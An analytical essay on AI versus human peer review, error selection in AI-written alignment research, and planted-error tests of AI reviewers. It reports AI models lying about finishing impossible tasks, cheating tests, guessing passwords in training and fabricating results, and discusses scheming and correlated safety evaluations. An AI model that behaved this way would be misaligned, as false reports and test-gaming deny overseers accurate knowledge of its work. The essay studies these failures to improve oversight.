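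In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared AI and human reviews directly instead of relying on conference decisions. They used 124 papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts to help academics improve their drafts. The human reviews were unusually good, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality.

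Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with only the manuscript and the instructions given to the human reviewers, and once with a custom prompt and web search. GPT-5.5, from a different company, listed the topics relevant to each paper, then compared the reviews on those topics and overall. Former journal editors also judged a sample without knowing which reviews were AI-written. The AI reviews won on every criterion by wide margins. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

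King and Worthington anticipated the objection that AI judges favor AI prose. To test this, they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and they checked the claims in each review against the manuscript. They did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers.

Nine days later Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objected to both the AI and the human judges. He argued that AI models think alike and that the editors had not read the papers closely enough to assess a review's scientific depth. On the first point he cited Baumann and colleagues, whose paper predates King and Worthington's. Baumann's team had AI reviewers built on GPT and Claude models score 60 ICLR submissions. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with human scores, so choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee an independent opinion. But AI models'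 shared taste can't explain why the human editors also preferred the AI reviews, so Heng Li's case depends heavily on his second point. An editor who hasn't studied the paper can tell that a criticism is specific and well argued, but will have more trouble telling whether it is right.

Journals ask several people to review a paper because they notice different things. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviews of the same paper resembled one another more than human reviews did, and that AI reviewers reused stock questions across unrelated papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 22% of papers, while the most common human phrases appeared in under 1%. A second AI review may therefore add little to the first, even if each AI review were better than each human one.

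They also compared how well human and AI scores in real ICLR reviews predicted the conference's decisions. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher 82% of the time and the average AI score 71%. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the decisions rested partly on those same reviews. People also wrote most of the reviews, so the human average probably drew on more of them.

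In the largest trial, AAAI, another major AI conference, gave every paper in full review for its 2026 meeting one AI review, 22,977 in all, at a cost of less than a dollar each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of the authors and committee members who had to use the reviews. The AI reviews were labeled as such, gave no score, and replaced no human reviewer. Respondents rated individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2, and the AI reviews scored higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest lead, 0.67 points, was for identifying technical errors.

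In written comments, respondents most often criticised the AI reviews for assessing novelty, significance and impact poorly, then for dwelling on minor issues and being too long. Among committee members, 49% agreed that the AI review had overlooked points a human reviewer would probably have caught, and 14% disagreed. Only 14% of members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. So respondents gave the AI reviewers more credit for assessing the parts of a paper that have something close to a right answer than for assessing the parts that don't.

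Respondents knew which reviews were AI-written and chose whether to answer. The 5,834 responses came from a conference with over 28,000 committee members in addition to authors, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to reply. Authors also filled in 2,500 questionnaires about human reviews but only 575 about AI reviews, which made the comparison uneven.

Respondents to the AAAI survey thought the AI reviews were more likely than the human ones to contain technical errors, whereas King and Worthington found far fewer incorrect claims in the AI reviews than in the human ones. The model may explain some of the difference, since King and Worthington used Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than the 2025 AAAI reviews. They also counted claims that failed a check, while the AAAI survey asked respondents for their impressions.

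Heng Li concludes that AI reviews are generally no better than human reviews when authors or reviewers judge them. This fits a smaller study he cites, in which authors preferred human reviews on everything but clarity and politeness. It conflicts with the AAAI survey, in which authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Li replies that those authors did not have to answer the AI's criticisms point by point, which journals usually require, and that no study has yet tested AI reviews under that condition.

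Other comparisons had closer results than King and Worthington's. King and Worthington cite one study in which human reviewers of 119 medical articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, and another in which two editors at a cardiology journal rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had scientists assess each criticism separately, GPT-5.2's reviews equalled or beat the best human review on 48.6% of papers. Current AI reviews are probably at least as useful to authors as an average human review, and they are much cheaper. It is still unclear whether they are as good at judging a paper's importance.

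### Citations and predicted scores

Citation counts are a measure that does not depend on a reviewer's opinion. Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for the papers submitted to it. Among the 414 accepted papers, review scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which suggests that reviewers recognise weak papers better than strong ones. Part of the difference may be statistical, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower the correlation. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

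Without ground truth, we can't tell whether these correlations are low because reviewers misjudge quality or because citations measure something else. Cortes and Lawrence found that the best predictor of an accepted paper's citations was how confident its reviewers had been in their own assessments (a correlation of 0.25). They suspect that clear writing makes reviewers confident and also attracts citations.

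Citations also take years to arrive, and a laboratory's internal plans will never receive any. In *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025) tried to predict citations and review scores using submissions from the reviewing platform OpenReview. Citations were easier to predict than review scores. A simple model that saw only the title and abstract predicted better than AI reviewers, though it agreed with human reviewers less than human reviewers agreed with one another.

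That success is a reason for caution, because a model that is not given the experiments cannot assess whether they were sound. Its predictions must depend on something else, such as the topic or the way the abstract presents the findings. These may be good predictors for human papers, but an AI system that picks fashionable topics and writes polished abstracts could score well whatever the quality of its experiments.

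A new evaluation system can also look good because it is compared with a weak standard. In *My Peer Review of The 1%*, Blekhman criticises the developers of QED, a system for evaluating preprints, for comparing it with journal rank, which most researchers already consider a poor guide to quality. Blekhman would prefer a comparison with independent reviews by experts in the field. Given the NeurIPS results, even that comparison would leave much uncertainty about how well QED judges quality.

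### What a preference between reviews can show

Suppose a paper has four serious flaws, and two reviews identify the same two and miss the other two. One review makes twelve criticisms and the other makes three. An editor may prefer the longer review for its thoroughness or the shorter one for its focus. That preference may be a good guide to which review will help the author more, but it doesn't depend on how many flaws the reviews missed, because the editor doesn't know about those.

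Readers can check the criticisms in a review, so King and Worthington's count of incorrect claims is better evidence of accuracy than any of their preference results, and it favours the AI. But a reviewer can keep the rate of incorrect claims low by raising only safe points. In the AI Scientist-v2 case, even if every criticism the workshop reviewers made was correct, comparing their reviews would not have revealed the overlap between training and test data.

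A laboratory that uses an AI reviewer to judge research needs to know the reviewer's sensitivity (the share of bad work it flags) and specificity (the share of good work it passes). Outperforming human reviewers in every comparison does not establish either rate, because the human reviewers' own rates are unknown. Estimating sensitivity requires papers with known flaws, which researchers usually obtain by planting the errors themselves.

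## Why some errors survive review and mislead in bulk

The flaws that reviewers miss are mostly the kinds they are bad at noticing, rather than a random sample of all flaws. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that a developer could therefore check its AI-produced safety research thoroughly and still reach a confident conclusion that is badly wrong.

### An argument that needs no sabotage

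Their argument concerns a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. An AI system does alignment research on its successor, which then does the same for the next system, and people hand over more of the work each time. At every step the developer needs an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. A scheming system covertly and strategically pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the first system in the chain is not scheming, so their argument does not depend on an AI system sabotaging the research.

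The argument has four premises:

1. The developer needs an assessment that shows a low risk, and the stated probability has to be accurate.
2. Producing that assessment involves hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Research by AI systems will therefore contain errors that nobody detects, and these will be harder to find than the errors in human research.
4. In alignment research, it is unsafe to wait for later events to expose an error.

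If all four hold, AI systems have to do hard-to-supervise work reliably on the first attempt. Developers can't achieve this by training on human approval, because people approve some wrong answers to such tasks.

The second premise covers the two tasks described earlier, deciding how much a stand-in measurement reveals and combining results that may all be wrong together. Bowkis and colleagues add the task of steering a body of research, which involves choosing which directions deserve resources and noticing when the whole effort is too narrow. If nobody thinks to run an experiment, reviewers have no output from it to criticize.

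The worry is harder to dismiss because it doesn't assume sabotage. A developer could answer concerns about sabotage by showing that its system has no hidden goals, but an honest system that learned from flawed human judgements will still repeat the flaws. The definition of scheming also excludes isolated cheating, so a system could count as safe to use for research and still occasionally fake a result.

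### What an imperfect judge selects

Suppose the laboratory's system writes about 30 drafts of a plan for one experiment, and a judge picks the best. The scores average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the winning draft gets 5.5, which is about what the best of 30 would usually get. Each score is the sum of the draft's true quality and the judge's error. If the two are independent and follow bell curves, the expected quality of the winner is:

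expected quality = 3.5 + (5.5 − 3.5) × σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ_e²)

Here σ_q is the standard deviation of quality and σ_e is the standard deviation of the judge's error. If they are equal, the fraction is one half and the expected quality is 4.5. The winner is still better than the average draft, but half of its two-point lead is error. If σ_e is twice σ_q, which is plausible for fuzzy work, only a fifth of the lead is real.

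The judge in this example is unbiased, since its errors average zero over the 30 drafts. The exaggeration comes entirely from picking the highest score. A second judge with independent errors would reveal the exaggeration by scoring the winner at 4.5 on average. If the second judge's errors correlated at 0.5 with the first's, it would score the winner at 5.0 on average and appear to confirm most of the lead.

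Selection also changes which flaws remain. Suppose 200 of the year's 400 plans are sound, 100 have a conspicuous flaw that reviewers catch 90% of the time, and 100 have a subtle flaw that they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers reject 100 plans and approve 300. A third of the approved plans are still flawed, and nine in ten of those have the subtle flaw.

Suppose the laboratory then trains its system to write plans like the approved ones, and the next 400 drafts have the same mix of sound and flawed plans as that approved set. Reviewers reject only 24 of them, so the rejection rate falls from 25% to 6%. The drafts have improved, since a third are flawed instead of half. But the share of flawed plans among those that pass review has fallen only from 33% to 29%, much less than the drop in the rejection rate suggests.

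Training on human approval repeats this kind of selection over a very large number of outputs, and Bowkis and colleagues call the result optimisation pressure. In the example, subtle flaws slowly become rarer because reviewers catch a few of them, but a flaw that raises the score would become more common. One candidate is leaving out the control experiment most likely to weaken a conclusion, because the paper's argument then looks cleaner.

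The statistics of selection are not in doubt, but Bowkis and colleagues cite no experiment that measures how strong the effect is in research. A similar failure has occurred in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports how the company tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes practice tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. Some tasks opened on a login page without supplying a password, and the training rewarded the model for guessing one. Anthropic audited these practice environments and found that about half either rewarded cheating or left an obvious opening for it.

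Anthropic had checked the environments before using them. Anthropic says the check failed because it had used older, weaker models that couldn't find some of the loopholes, and because it hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods. A more capable model then found the loopholes that the check had missed during training. People noticed fairly early in the run by reading what the model had done, but password guessing is easier to recognise than a slightly uninformative experiment.

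### False claims of success

Bowkis and colleagues cite the two rates given earlier for impossible coding tasks, 45% and 29%, as evidence that current systems produce misleading work. Both come from the developers' system cards, and the table adds figures for other models. The rates aren't comparable across settings because evaluators counted different things.

| Model | Setting | Behaviour counted | Rate |
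|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Impossible coding task | Lying about having finished | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | Impossible coding task | Lying about having finished | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Impossible coding task | Lying about having finished | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Impossible coding tasks | Trying to cheat the tests | 45% (37.5% when told not to) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Impossible coding tasks | Trying to cheat the tests | 45% (12.5% when told not to) |
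| Claude Opus 4.6 | Training tasks | Final report contradicts what the model did | 0.59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | The same training tasks | Final report contradicts what the model did | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Real coding tasks at OpenAI | Conduct a user would strongly object to | 0.25% |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose findings OpenAI included in the model's system card. GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive on any of Apollo's other tests for covert misconduct. The rate depends heavily on what counts as a lie. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, on the same kind of task, a stricter definition cut the rate for the earlier GPT-5 from 57% to 2.1%.

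Telling a model not to cheat can prevent much of the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.6 by default but far less often when instructed not to. However, nobody can write such an instruction for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

Newer figures are mixed. False reports in training have become rarer over successive Anthropic models, and in simulated conversations Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have finished a task less often than its predecessors did. But OpenAI acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model is more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding work. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI's examples of conduct that users would strongly object to include making up research results. Even at a rate of one task in 400, the laboratory would have about one such incident a year among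 its experiment plans.

The low rates partly reflect how evaluators measured them. The 0.18% figure comes from a classifier, an AI model that labels training episodes, which Anthropic built to flag only clear-cut contradictions. It would miss a report that was misleading but literally accurate. Attempts to cheat were much more common than false reports. On the tasks that recent models shared, Anthropic flagged attempts in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 at the low end, though training rewarded few of these attempts. Rates were highest on impossible tasks, which Anthropic tests less than it would like and lists among the possible blind spots of its main behavioural audit.

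Cheating can distort measurements even on tasks with clear success criteria. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The Decoder reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is 11 or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the model's cheating. If nobody had detected the cheating, METR would presumably have published the higher figure as a measure of ability.

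Somebody caught all of these errors, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many current errors are fairly easy to catch, but they worry about the errors that will replace them. If the measured rates keep falling, the models may be becoming more honest in general or only where developers can check, and the figures in the table are compatible with either explanation.

### Unfamiliar mistakes, volume and arguments nobody can follow

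Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research, and the evidence for these reasons varies.

AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't look for them. In one example, an AI agent writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model being tested can read the file name and infer that it is in a test. A person would be unlikely to make this mistake, and would fix it immediately after noticing it. But models can also recognise who wrote a text from small cues in the wording, so a test's style could reveal that it is a test, and a reviewer reading every line might see nothing wrong.

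That example is hypothetical, and it is hard to say how common unfamiliar mistakes are. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 gives five examples of the model falling short of human researchers. Two involve fabrication, three involve ignoring a correction, and two involve skipping an easy check, with some overlap. Careless people also skip checks, but a colleague who fabricated things as casually would soon lose their job. People spotted all five failures, so the list can't show how many mistakes they missed.

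The argument from volume has better support. If reviewers have 200 hours for 400 plans, they can spend half an hour on each. With 4,000 plans in the same time, they have three minutes for each. The number of errors rises tenfold even if the error rate stays the same, and hurried reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 review of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. Conference submissions have grown, which shows that the extra volume is real. Volume is also the easiest of these problems to control, because a laboratory can refuse to use more research than it has time to check.

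A single error does more damage when AI systems choose their own measures. People now usually define the score that a research agent tries to improve. If an agent instead invents an honesty score with a hidden flaw, every later study that tries to improve that score will repeat the flaw. Reviewers who check those studies one at a time will find that each used the accepted measure correctly.

The most speculative reason is that a sound argument for the safety of a far more capable system may use concepts that people don't have. The closest existing case is the Riemann proof, which nobody can read in full but Lean can check. But an argument that an AI model is safe depends on claims about how the model will behave, which no program can confirm from axioms.

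### Ten studies that share an assumption

A developer can combine studies wrongly even if each one is sound given its stated uncertainty, because the studies may share a method or a theory and their human reviewers may share a bias. AI research adds another shared source of error, because hundreds of research agents may be copies of one model with the same training. The correlated scores of Baumann and colleagues' AI reviewers suggest that even agents built on different models may share errors.

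Developers' own safety tests have the same weakness. Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated investigations to audit Mythos 5.1. Claude Mythos 5 (an earlier model) or a variant of it conducted each investigation, and Mythos 5 also judged the results. Anything that Mythos 5 systematically misses could be absent from all 4,100 results, however consistent they look.

Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't scheming, where all ten assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave like people. They give no figures, but some simple ones show how much the assumption matters. Suppose each study is three times likelier to come out favourable if the model is safe than if it is dangerous. If the ten studies are independent, ten favourable results favour safety by:

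3¹⁰ = 59,049 to 1

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case the studies would come out favourable just as often for a dangerous model as for a safe one. Set the probability of ten favourable results from a safe model to 1 unit. For a dangerous model, the probability is then:

0.9 × 1/59,049 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1 units

So the results favour safety by only about 10 to 1. A developer who began with even odds and assumed independence would put the chance of danger at about 1 in 59,000, when the correct figure is about 1 in 11. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the theory is wrong, and more studies of the same kind would not reduce it.

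| Favourable studies | Odds if independent | Odds with a 10% chance of shared failure | Odds with a 1% chance of shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 8.3 to 1 |
| 4 | 81 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 45 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 99.8 to 1 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 10 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

After four studies, the developer already has 90% of the evidence that this line of research can provide. An eleventh study that gave the same threefold support without relying on the theory would raise the odds from 10:1 to about 30:1, more than any number of further studies that relied on it would.

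The limit of 10 to 1 depends on how often a study comes out favourable when the theory is wrong. If a wrong theory gives favourable results two-thirds as often as a correct theory does for a safe model, ten favourable results give odds of about 515 to 1, which is still over a hundred times weaker than the figure for independent studies. The more pessimistic limit of 10 to 1 is reasonable if the research agents have learned that reviewers like favourable results.

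In practice nobody knows the 10%. Some shared assumptions are easy to list, such as two papers relying on the same technique to examine a model's internals, but others are unknown. Checking studies in pairs isn't enough, because a group of studies can be linked even when no two of them are correlated. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible would become unreliable at once.

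Safety engineers use a partial remedy called Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each claim depends on others. These diagrams make known assumptions explicit, but they leave out assumptions nobody has thought of. A developer could also have an AI system pick out a few key papers, which would make the links easier to trace. But choosing which papers matter is another task that is hard to supervise, so the developer would have to trust the system's judgement.

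Bowkis and colleagues suggest a different kind of condensation, in which an agent produces a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A separate agent then tries to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy is the score. People could read the new studies more carefully than the full collection. But if the original papers share a false assumption, the new studies score highest when they accurately reproduce the papers' false conclusions.

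### Correcting errors before they do harm

Bowkis and colleagues accept that later work exposes many of the errors that reviewers miss. They argue that alignment research can't rely on this, because an over-optimistic safety assessment may cause harm before anyone finds the error. Under the plan they describe, a dangerous system that passed its assessment would also do the research on its successor. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system, the chance of at least one such mistake over five generations would be about 23%.

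So far, deployment has left room to correct mistakes. Anthropic removed the faulty computer-use environments from later training runs, and developers regularly find misconduct in released models and train against it. Bowkis and colleagues reply that developers can test their methods reliably only on systems weaker than people, which do limited damage and often state their intentions openly in their written reasoning. The disagreement is about whether problems will still appear in a mild form before a system can cause irreversible harm. Successful tests alone won't settle it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

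Human research also has most of the faults that Bowkis and colleagues describe. People write to please reviewers, adopt their field's assumptions and leave out inconvenient controls. The argument's third premise, that errors in AI research will be harder to find than errors in human research, has the least direct evidence. Bowkis and colleagues say only that AI research "could" contain more errors than equivalent human research after review. One close audit of AI research agents found no significant misrepresentation in their work. This finding counts against the view that agents routinely disguise poor results, but it is weaker evidence about mistakes that both the agents and the auditors would overlook.

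A developer that accepts the argument has to find a better training signal than approval. One option is to break a hard judgement into parts that people can check, but according to Bowkis and colleagues, this doesn't solve the problem of correlated evidence. The other is to train on an easier task and hope that the skill carries over. For example, a developer that wants a system to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest could train it to predict the known results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the system could learn to predict their results perfectly and still be unable to design a better test.

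## Measuring what reviewers miss

A developer can't count the errors its checks miss, because nobody has found them. But it can insert known errors into documents and count how many its judge finds. Researchers have tested human reviewers this way since at least the 1990s, and have run many such tests on AI reviewers in the past two years.

### Planting an error

A planted-error test begins with a paper that the testers have reason to think is sound, usually because it passed peer review. They change the text so that one of its claims no longer holds, for example by describing a way of assigning patients to treatments that would bias the comparison, and record what they changed. The judge reviews the altered paper without seeing that record. The share of planted errors that the judge points out is an estimate of its sensitivity. To estimate specificity, the testers also have the judge review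 the unaltered paper, where any objection may be a false alarm.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn inserted eight weaknesses into a paper that the medical journal BMJ had already accepted (*Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, 1998). The 221 reviewers who returned a report noticed an average of two. Schroter, Black and colleagues tested 607 BMJ reviewers on three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the major errors, depending on the paper, and training made little difference.

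In October 2026 a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California repeated the 2008 test on 15 language models. According to *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, an article on the Polish technology site Geekweek, the human reviewers had found 27% of the errors, while the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96% and the weakest found more than half. The models might have seen the old papers in training, so the team also tested them on 58 clinical trials published in 2026, in which Opus 5.5 found 99% of the errors.

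The gap between people and models is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The journal had not asked its reviewers to list every error, and a reviewer who had found one fatal flaw had little reason to look for another. The computer scientist Nihar Shah pointed out that a language model keeps looking for errors after finding one. Slava Gomenyuk reported for the Russian science site N + 1 (2026) that two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, graded the reviews, including those by another Anthropic model. But they graded blind and against a fixed answer key, which leaves less room for favouritism than a general judgement of quality would.

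### Who decides how hard the errors are

A score of 99% on one test doesn't mean that a judge finds 99% of errors in general. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to plant errors in 623 papers from ICML, a machine-learning conference. For each paper, a model listed the central claims and then rewrote one or more passages to undermine each claim. A fresh copy of the same model threw out errors that looked too easy. It then searched the altered papers for the remaining errors, and Xi and colleagues discarded every error it found. Only 7% of GPT-5's 9,154 errors and 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025 survived. Xi and colleagues lost some of these for technical reasons and kept one error per paper from each planting model, which left 713 pairs of a paper and an error.

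Human checkers looked at 118 of the planted errors and judged 110 to be genuine scientific errors. Most of the invalid ones only restated a simplification or limitation already in the paper.

Five models then searched the altered papers. Each could name at most ten passages per paper, so a model couldn't score well by flagging everything. GPT-5 did best, finding 39.1% of the errors with ten guesses and 19.2% with three. Since the filter had removed the errors that a model could easily find, 39.1% is weak evidence of how many errors GPT-5 would find in an ordinary flawed paper. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker on the same model and planted 90 errors in five of their own papers. The checker found 60.0% of these errors, some of which were simple miscalculations while others required specialist knowledge.

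In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, working from a list of 62 kinds of error. He had the opposite problem, as the models found the first set too easily for the test to be useful. The errors he made by inserting text were too basic, so he made harder ones by deleting it. He removed a required statistical transformation from one paper and the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure from another. The best system found 71 of the 100 errors in the revised set.

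If Litvak had published his first version, readers would have concluded that AI reviewers catch nearly everything. Both versions used similar models, and only the errors changed. A detection rate therefore depends on both the judge and the set of errors, and whoever writes the errors can raise or lower it substantially. It's most useful for comparing judges on the same set.

In two other tests from late 2026, researchers planted errors in existing papers. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, planted one methodological or statistical flaw suited to the field in each of 200 articles published that year in 20 leading journals, including Nature, Science and Cell. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy contained four errors: one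 in the mathematics, one in the numbers, one in what the paper said about a cited source, and one of a general kind, such as a contradiction between the abstract and the body. The errors came in three grades, from subtle to blatant.

| Test | Planted errors | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | 713, one per paper, with easy ones removed | 20% to 39% across five models | Not measured, but at most ten guesses per paper |
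| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, six per altered copy of five papers | 60% for one checker | 17% of 316 flags in published papers |
| Litvak | 100, ten per paper | 30% to 71% across eleven systems, 93% combined | Not measured |
| Hamroun | 200, one per published article | 17.0% to 60.5% across four models | 75.6% of reviews of the originals asked for major revision or rejection |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357, four per altered copy of 30 preprints | 1% to 71% in astrophysics, 2% to 81% in machine learning | Under 10% of flags for most of twelve systems |

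The lowest detection rates from Zubeldia and colleagues belong to two small models that other researchers had trained on review data. But rates also varied widely among leading models given the same one-sentence request for a referee report. In astrophysics, they ranged from 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 61% for GPT-5.5. A laboratory therefore can't assume a typical detection rate for AI reviewers and has to test the one it uses.

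A test of an AI reviewer also has to use the instructions the reviewer normally gets. Zubeldia and colleagues ran Claude Code, an AI agent that can write and run programs, with two prompts and the same tools. The agent found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when a short prompt just asked for a referee report, and 61% when a long prompt gave detailed checking instructions. It wrote 21 multi-line programs to check the papers' claims under the long prompt and none under the short one. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found a similar effect with two older models. The models detected 12.1% of 145 errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to verify the paper's claims.

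### Errors of omission

Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one case, he deleted a paper's statements that the researchers had preregistered their analysis (committed to it in advance) and had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would ask about this, because without these statements a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported the one that worked.

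An inserted mistake usually conflicts with another part of the paper, so a judge can find it by comparing passages. A deletion may leave the text consistent, and the judge then notices it only by knowing what the paper should have contained. The same is true of a missing control experiment. Seven errors from one author's test in one field are weak evidence that judges generally miss omissions, but such a tendency would matter a great deal for experiment plans.

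Reviewers also tend to miss errors that they could only find by checking other sources. In the astrophysics papers, most systems found a large share of the numerical errors but at most 27% of the misrepresented citations. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves and reads the cited papers, and it found 47%. Claude Code could also retrieve them but never did. In the machine learning papers, Skepthical's advantage disappeared, probably because the models' existing knowledge of that literature was enough to detect false descriptions of it.

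An AI reviewer can write reviews that score well for quality and still miss most errors. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, trained a reviewer that keeps a log of claims to check and evidence found. It had the highest average quality score of the systems they compared, and human evaluators preferred its reviews on three of four criteria. On a separate test, it found 27% of planted logical errors, while the strongest rival found 21%. The quality scores therefore matched the error test on which reviewer was best, but they did not show that it missed about three-quarters of the errors.

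All of these tests work best on the parts of research with clear right and wrong answers, because whoever plants an error has to know that it is one. Zubeldia and colleagues leave out missing controls, the adequacy of experiments and the importance of the work because these generally lack a clear ground truth. A laboratory could plant a wrong formula in an experiment plan, or an overlap between training and test data. It would have more trouble planting the slight losses in quality that make up diffuse underperformance, because its own experts might disagree about which version of a plan was better.

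### False alarms when errors are rare

A judge can reach perfect sensitivity by objecting to everything. Litvak's results show some sign of this. GPT-5.5 found the most errors, 71 with high reasoning effort, but it made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right.

False alarms are hard to measure because the unaltered papers often contain mistakes of their own. When Bianchi and colleagues ran their checker on 2,500 published machine-learning papers, it flagged at least one mistake in 99% of them. Human experts reviewed 316 flags from 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%), though most of the mistakes were minor. Counting all of these flags as false alarms would have been wrong in most cases.

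This complicates Hamroun's results as well. The four models recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of their 800 reviews of the original articles, which he reads as low specificity. Some of those articles may have deserved it, since passing review at Nature doesn't prove a paper sound. But the share of harsh verdicts on the same 200 articles ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another, so at least one model must have been badly calibrated, and a model that recommends major revision for every paper can't help separate sound papers from flawed ones.

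Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of models and some mechanical checks to decide which flags on the unaltered papers were clearly false. For most systems, under 10% of flags were, though human experts didn't check these decisions. Objections to the mathematics were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading systems combined, 30% of these objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of the flags a judge raised, while specificity is a share of the good work it reviewed, so a judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

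The difference matters most when errors are rare. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tested twelve models on checking calculations in medical physics. The best five, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors, most of them large, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct calculations. If only 1% of the calculations in real use are wrong, a judge with exactly those rates would check 10,000 calculations and catch 97 of the 100 wrong ones, but it would also flag 396 correct ones. Only about a fifth of the calculations it flagged would be wrong. For the other seven models, *MedPhysBench* puts that share at 9% or less when they see only the result of a calculation. A tired human who follows up such alarms may soon stop taking them seriously.

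For aggregate monitoring the false alarms do less harm, because a laboratory that knows both rates can subtract them. If a judge flags a share f of all plans, the true share of flawed plans is:

true share = (f − false-alarm rate)/(sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 25% of the laboratory's 400 plans, and in tests it flagged 60% of plans with planted errors and 10% of sound ones. The estimated share of flawed plans is then (0.25 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 30%, or 120 plans. But if the judge flags only 30% of plans with genuine flaws, the same calculation gives 75%, or 300 plans.

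### From planted errors to genuine ones

Software engineers have made this kind of estimate since the 1970s, under the name of error seeding. Before testing a program, they insert some known bugs. The testers then search for bugs without knowing which ones were inserted, and the share of seeded bugs they find is taken as their catch rate for genuine ones too:

genuine errors ≈ genuine errors found/share of planted errors found

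Suppose a laboratory plants 20 errors in a batch of experiment plans. Its reviewers find 12 of these, along with 30 genuine errors. They caught 60% of the planted errors, so the batch contained about 30/0.6 = 50 genuine errors, of which they missed about 20.

With only 20 planted errors, chance can considerably affect the measured catch rate. Finding 12 of 20 is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 39% and 78%, so the batch may have contained between 38 and 78 genuine errors. The laboratory can narrow that range by planting more errors.

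Planting more errors doesn't help if genuine errors are harder to find than planted ones. If reviewers are half as likely to catch a genuine error, they caught 30% of them, so the batch contained 100 and 70 got through. The reviewers' results would look the same in this case as in the first one.

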